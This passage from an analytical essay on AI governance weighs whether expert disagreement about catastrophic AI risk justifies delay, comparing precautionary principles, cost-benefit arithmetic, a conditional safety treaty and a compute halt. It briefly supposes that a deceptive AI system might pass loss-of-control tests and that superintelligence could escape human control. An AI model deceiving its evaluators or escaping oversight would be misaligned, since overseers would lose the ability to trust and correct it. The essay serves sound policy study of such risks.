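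Britain's position changed most clearly. A year after Lammy had offered resilience, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards. His reason was that the heads of AI companies had said they couldn't be left to prevent disaster alone. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. In the passage Borenstein and Peltz quote, Miliband credits the industry, not the UN panel.

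Executives' warnings may be more persuasive than scientists' because executives seem to be speaking against their own interests. Miliband may also have believed the executives partly because Bengio's panel had been making similar points. The reports and the warnings came too close together for their effects to be measured separately. The timing suggests that the attack and the executives mattered more than the reports, since RTL Today traces the weeks of growing worry back to OpenAI's disclosure, but only internal government papers could confirm this.

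Trump responded publicly to the firmer science by rejecting it more strongly. The day after the panel's brief, he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail.

Although the president calls the danger a hoax, his government was less dismissive in private. That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the two countries held their first dialogue on AI. Officials may have wanted protection against Chinese accidents or cyberattacks without believing that AI could destroy humanity. Either way, the case suggests that two governments can cooperate on a danger without describing it the same way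 in public, so long as the commitment is small.

### Did opposition to limits produce the doubt?

The influence may run the other way. Governments that already oppose limits may look for reasons to doubt the danger, much as industries threatened by climate policy did.

Trump's statements are the clearest evidence that expert agreement might not have changed what governments did. He called fears of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". His delegate at the UN had already grouped existential risk with climate catastrophism. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are causing warming, and Trump still dismisses their findings, so agreement among AI scientists probably would not have persuaded him either.

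The order of events is also consistent with opposition to regulation coming before doubts about the risk. Vance objected to regulation in February 2025 because he said it would hold back industry. The dismissal of "so-called" existential risks followed seven months later, and Trump's claim of a hoax came a year after that, when pressure for guardrails was at its height. So the public denials became stronger as the demand for limits grew. But these men may have privately doubted the risk all along, in which case their doubts could have been sincere and come before their opposition to regulation.

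Governments can also influence which experts other countries hear. According to a United Nations transcript, the United States convened a Security Council meeting on AI in December 2024 where the speakers included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. LeCun is the best-known scientific critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity. The invitation alone doesn't show that the United States wanted to spread doubt, since Biden was still president and both speakers were obvious choices for a meeting on AI.

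Companies can sustain uncertainty without publicly disputing anything, by withholding information about what their systems can do. Chatham House notes that developers have strong commercial reasons to do this. The resulting gaps in the evidence make it harder for outside experts to agree. If governments then delay regulation because of those gaps, commercial interests have helped to cause both the scientific disagreement and the lack of rules.

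Opponents of regulation don't always need doubt about the risks, however. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for the large models that underlie many AI products. They argued that strict rules would make European companies less competitive, an argument that didn't require claiming the models were safe.

The AI companies also departed from the usual pattern of industry denial in 2026. The heads of two leading companies asked the UN for rules, while the US president accused their industry of seeking regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Roytburg offers a less generous reason for their appeal, which is that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, which customers can use but not download. Clément Delangue, the head of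 Hugging Face, told the same Council meeting that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. His view also suits his business, since Hugging Face hosts open models.

### Competing to define the risk

The Inquirer column *AI's greatest risk*, by an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, extends this suspicion to countries. It argues that governments now choose the rules that suit them and describe the risk to match, rather than identifying a risk first and then designing rules for it. In this account, Americans emphasise existential risks from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley indispensable to any solution. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthiness, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western control of the subject. The columnist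 concludes that a consensus on risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that different systems of governance should compete to prove their worth.

The column is a useful warning against treating every official statement about risk as a scientific opinion. But its description of the United States was already out of date by September 2025, when Kratsios dismissed existential risks as an ideological fixation. If stressing those risks gave the US government a strategic advantage, it would be hard to explain why it ridiculed them. The column's theory is also difficult to disprove, because a critic can find some national interest behind almost any description of a danger.

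Governments' own disputes provide more specific evidence. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He named two American models with advanced hacking abilities as examples of the threat. Pakistan warned the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American export restrictions on advanced chips. Pakistan is a founding member of the 29-country World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July to promote shared access to AI.

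These governments disagreed about whose AI was dangerous, and feared that others would use a safety treaty to keep them behind. They did not deny that AI is dangerous. More agreement among scientists could help a little, because an account of the risk that Chinese, American and Pakistani scientists all supported would be harder to dismiss as an American trick. The UN panel's membership serves this purpose. But scientific agreement would not remove the fear of being kept behind, because scientists can't guarantee that Pakistan, for example, will be allowed to buy chips.

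### What remains once the other causes are counted

Even if every AI expert had agreed in 2023 that loss of control was likely, the United States and China would still have faced the same obstacles to a binding agreement. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections of confidential models, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home. Bengio also told the Security Council that effective agreements would need new verification technology "because countries may not trust each other".

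Expert agreement might have weakened the motive for racing. A government that was certain superintelligence would escape everyone's control would gain nothing by building it first. Chatham House describes superintelligence as both a prize and, for whoever loses the race, an existential danger, but this reasoning makes sense only if the winner expects to keep control. Expert disagreement about control therefore supports the rivalry to some extent, because it lets governments hope that winning is safe. This is the strongest argument that the disagreement had an indirect effect, but it is entirely an inference. No official quoted in these debates has said that their country would stop racing if scientists agreed, and Trump, the leader most committed to the race, says he doesn't believe the danger exists.

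Disagreement could also matter through domestic politics, because a president who calls the danger a hoax loses less support among voters and legislators when scientists are divided. That effect is hard to estimate for AI because the main warnings in September 2026 came from company heads as well as scientists, and Trump dismissed both.

Expert disagreement could explain the most about governments that are not competing to lead in AI. American and Chinese opposition does not prevent Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore from signing a treaty with each other, and all four have asked for mandatory testing. Such a treaty would leave out nearly all of the world's leading models, which is one good reason not to pursue it. According to Chatham House, countries in this position also worry about losing access to advanced AI if they regulate it strictly. Yet the four governments could still have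 proposed a treaty for others to join later. The smaller Nordic countries did much to bring about such a treaty on acid rain. The four may have held back partly because neither scientific body has told them how likely a catastrophe is or which limit would prevent one, though none of them has publicly given that as a reason.

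## Does disagreement about the odds justify waiting?

The governments that refused limits on AI did not cite disagreement among experts, but that disagreement could still be a good reason to wait. Whether it is depends on a limit's drawbacks and how well the limit would work, as well as on how likely a catastrophe is.

### When the odds matter

A limit is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

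where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the limit, *r* is the share of that risk the limit removes, *L* is the loss if catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the limit, including any benefits people give up.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and the limit costs 1 and halves the risk. The limit then breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 2 per cent, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1. An expert who puts the probability at 20 per cent should support the limit, and one who puts it at 0.4 per cent should oppose it. If the limit costs only 0.1, the break-even probability falls to 0.2 per cent and both experts should support it.

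| Probability of catastrophe | Value of halving the risk | If the limit costs 1 | If the limit costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2 | Oppose | Support |
| 2% | 1 | Indifferent | Support |
| 20% | 10 | Support | Support |

These numbers are invented, but surveys of AI experts and forecasters have produced estimates about as far apart. Such a gap matters for burdensome limits but may not matter at all for limits that impose little burden.

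A government can average the experts' estimates, weighting each by the chance that the expert is right, without deciding who is right. If it gives the worried expert a one-in-twelve chance of being right and otherwise believes the sceptic, its own estimate is just over 2 per cent, enough to justify the more expensive limit. Disagreement is therefore no reason to use the lowest estimate. But the highest estimate has a lot of influence on this average, so the government also has to judge which estimates are credible enough to include.

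Experts who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether a limit is worth adopting. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 5 per cent, but one thinks the limit would remove half of it and the other a tenth. The first expects a reduction of 2.5 percentage points and the second 0.5. If the limit's drawbacks are equivalent to 1 percentage point of risk, the first would support it and the second would oppose it. How much risk a limit removes also depends on who accepts it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

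Estimates of the benefits lost to a long pause in AI development vary just as much. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases will think the loss very large. Daron Acemoglu, who forecasts modest economic gains from AI, has less reason to think so.

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements include a rule for acting before scientists are certain. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Article 3.3 of the United Nations climate convention applies the same idea to climate change, but uses "should" instead of "shall". It adds that measures should secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost".

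Both versions of this precautionary principle rule out unfinished science as a reason for delay, but neither requires governments to act regardless of cost.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle extends beyond the environment and already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether that threat exists. Their legal argument is contestable. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment.

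In a 2001 case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. By analogy, a government could restrict AI on the advice of worried experts even if most of the field disagreed with them, though the ruling doesn't require it to.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) to strong versions, which demand strict regulation of any possible risk even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates risks too, so such a rule ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Halting AI could delay medical advances that would have saved lives, and Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian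 governments could abuse the monitoring that a halt requires. A rule against taking any serious risk would therefore forbid both halting AI and not halting it.

This objection does not defeat the Rio and climate versions, which Sunstein calls sensible. The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends a strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He replies that it shifts the burden of proof, so a company has to investigate the dangers of its product before anyone is hurt, and that it doesn't require zero risk or ignore trade-offs. Shifting the burden suits AI in one respect, because the companies hold most of the evidence. But nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a strict burden of proof would for now work as a ban. Scholefield and colleagues report that even supporters of shifting the burden admit developers can't explain how their systems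 reach conclusions.

Sunstein also argues that people who invoke precaution tend to neglect forgone benefits, because they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. The law professor John McGinnis makes a similar case against regulating AI for existential risk, arguing that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while experts don't agree that the danger is real. However, only the benefits that a limit would prevent count against it. A ban on larger training runs, for example, would still let people use existing models.

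Druzin and colleagues point out that the treaties require measures to be cost-effective, which means choosing the cheapest way to achieve an aim, not weighing the aim against its cost. They add that Sunstein later supported an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This answers critics who cite Sunstein against all precaution about AI, but it doesn't establish how much a government should be willing to pay.

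Another objection is that the precautionary principle sets no threshold of evidence. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that its defenders must say how much evidence makes a harm a real possibility rather than a merely imaginable one. Every method of making decisions under uncertainty needs such a minimum, but the problem is worse for the precautionary principle because people turn to it when they have no reliable probabilities.

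The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to solve this by narrowing the principle. He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and they care relatively little about any extra gains those options offer. The bad outcomes must also be realistic. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that philosophers increasingly support a principle of this kind for catastrophes. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that any single rule can capture what careful people do, using counterexamples from navigation. For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because people who expect advanced AI to end poverty or disease care a great deal about what they would give up.

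*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons from decision theory to concentrate on the worst case. The first is that when nobody can give a precise probability, people should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. In the example above, a government would use 20 per cent and adopt the limit. But if it is equally pessimistic about the limit's cost and effectiveness, it again faces the paralysis Sunstein describes. The second reason is that worse outcomes may deserve extra weight even when the odds are known. Sunstein agrees that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, although it averages out to one death.

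Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends weighing costs against benefits instead of following the precautionary principle. This is good advice for most risks, but applying it to AI requires the probability of catastrophe, which experts disagree about.

### The value of waiting

Critics of early regulation argue that governments will know more later, which is a better reason to wait than uncertainty alone. McGinnis thinks the threat from AI is not imminent and that regulators should therefore wait until they understand it better.

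Suppose a government thinks the 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent estimates are equally likely to be right, and a study will soon settle which one is. Adopting the limit now yields a gain of 9 if the higher estimate is right (a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 1) and a loss of 0.8 if the lower one is, for an average gain of 4.1. If the government waits for the study and adopts the limit only if the higher estimate is right, the average gain is 4.5. Waiting is better because it avoids the loss of 0.8 if the lower estimate is right.

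That result assumes that the limit will work just as well later. If the delay reduces the share of risk it removes from 50 to 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 3.5 and the government should act now. Waiting and acting now are worth the same at 46 per cent, so even a small loss of effectiveness cancels the value of the information. The case for waiting is also weaker if the government can easily undo the limit. If it could lift the limit after the study, bearing only a quarter of the cost, acting now would be worth about 4.4.

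Druzin and colleagues compare AI with climate change in 1991, when scientists were less sure than they are now that people were causing it. Vanuatu's ambassador, speaking for small island states, said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Supporters of precaution also point to past warnings that governments ignored until the damage was done, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Those cases show that delay can do harm, but a fair test of precaution would also count the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

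Scher and colleagues give more specific reasons to think a limit on AI would work less well later:

- Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that plans to stop just in time may stop too late.
- Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as anyone who trains a new one.
- AI chips are spreading, and states may build secret facilities, so inspectors will have more to find.
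- Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could match today's systems with a hundredth of the computation.

A limit may also become cheaper or better designed with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop chips that can securely report how their owners use them. With such chips, governments could check compliance without gathering the hardware into supervised buildings. A government that waits might therefore get a less intrusive agreement, if someone develops the chips in the meantime.

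Delay is useful only if it produces information that would change the decision, and the evidence suggests it may not. The worried experts and sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together expected that even one of the most informative findings due by 2030 would barely narrow the gap between them. Some of the uncertainty about AI also exists because companies withhold evidence, and waiting alone won't make them release it. Disagreement about the odds therefore justifies delaying a limit only if the limit is expensive and hard to reverse, and if there is a realistic chance of learning something before it is too late for the limit to work.

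Governments can also act in proportion to the evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure of the risk, and even stronger evidence might justify regulation. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues recommend measures that countries could introduce now, including mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, security audits of developers, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

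### A treaty with a trigger

Governments that disagree about the odds could still agree in advance on what to do if a dangerous system appears. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" on this basis. It would cover civilian and military models, and they think it would have to include the United States and China.

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold for the computation used in training. They can revise it, and they can add other measures.
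2. Any model above the threshold has to undergo audits while its developers are still building it. Public auditors get access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the state concerned must make sure that development pauses.

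Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a figure for the threshold. The threshold selects models for inspection, so setting it somewhat too low causes unnecessary audits but doesn't stop anyone's work.

A sceptic can sign such a treaty believing that the institutes will never order a pause. Suppose that audits cost 0.1, a pause costs another 1, and the institutes order a pause only when the danger is real. The sceptic, who puts the danger at 0.4 per cent, expects a cost of about 0.1 and a benefit of 0.2, while the worried expert expects a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 10. Both should accept the treaty, even though they still disagree about the odds.

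The arrangement depends on how accurate the tests are. If the sceptic thinks the institutes would also stop one harmless project in five, the expected loss rises to about 0.3 and the treaty is no longer worth signing. A worried expert may instead fear that a dangerous model will pass. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that some specialists call testing more an art than a science, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe.

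The researcher Luca Righetti has proposed a way to make the trigger more convincing. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. Righetti suggests first deciding what result would persuade policymakers, then designing a test to look for it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Sceptics and worried experts could agree on a test like this before knowing its result. A comparable test for loss of control would be much harder to design, because a deceptive system might pass it.

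The proposal is ambiguous about the cases that experts would argue over most. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies only when they determine that it does. With a disputed model, they could be unconvinced that the risk is acceptable without having determined that it is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues also don't explain what happens if the American and Chinese testers disagree. Each country might be able to inspect only its own companies' models in depth, and would then have to trust its rival's verdict on the others.

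Experts would also have to agree on what level of risk is unacceptable. American regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. AI has no such agreed limit, and experts whose estimates of a model's risk differ by more than a factor of ten could not tell whether the model met one.

### A halt with conditions for lifting it

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the largest training runs first. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities.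 Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on computation ineffective.

The upper limit is slightly below the computation used to train some leading models of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it cautiously because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Their design therefore doesn't require experts to agree on when AI will become dangerous or whether a test could detect the danger. They also hope to win support from people who worry more about misuse, mass unemployment or international instability than about loss of control.

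It does require governments to believe that the risk justifies a very large sacrifice. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be intolerable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This comparison is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it leaves out the losses a halt would cause. If a halt removed 90 per cent of the risk and caused a loss of 5 on the scale used above, it would break even at a probability of about 5.6 per cent, so someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should support it but someone who puts it at 2 per cent should not.

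| | Conditional treaty | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first | Development continues under audit | Large training runs stop |
| What changes that | Institutes find an unacceptable risk | Governments decide that development is safe enough to resume |
| What experts needn't agree on | How likely a catastrophe is, or when | When AI will become dangerous, and whether tests would detect it |
| What they still have to settle | Which tests to trust and what risk is acceptable | Whether the risk justifies the cost, and when safety methods work |
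| Effect of too low a threshold | Unnecessary audits | Harmless systems banned |
| Effect of too high a threshold | Dangerous models escape audit | Dangerous models remain legal |

The halt postpones the need for scientific consensus until governments want to lift the halt. The possible conditions for lifting it include a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a years-long record of success. A small group of worried experts could then prolong the halt by disagreeing, just as sceptics can now help to delay a treaty. The United States and China could each veto proposals to relax the rules. The whaling ban is a warning, because most governments kept it after their scientists had agreed on a cautious way to set quotas.

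In both designs, experts who disagree about the odds would also disagree about the threshold, since those who think catastrophe is likely and near will want a lower one than those who think it is remote. The dispute would recur, because the threshold has to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Scholefield and colleagues leave revisions to the safety institutes, which is faster than renegotiating a treaty but gives a few technical officials a decision worth billions of dollars to the companies affected.

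Governments could begin with measures that both designs need, such as tracking sales of AI chips and locating the largest data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages. A chip register would not reduce the danger much by itself, but it would cost far less than a halt and make a later limit quicker to enforce. Even an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4 per cent could reasonably support the register.
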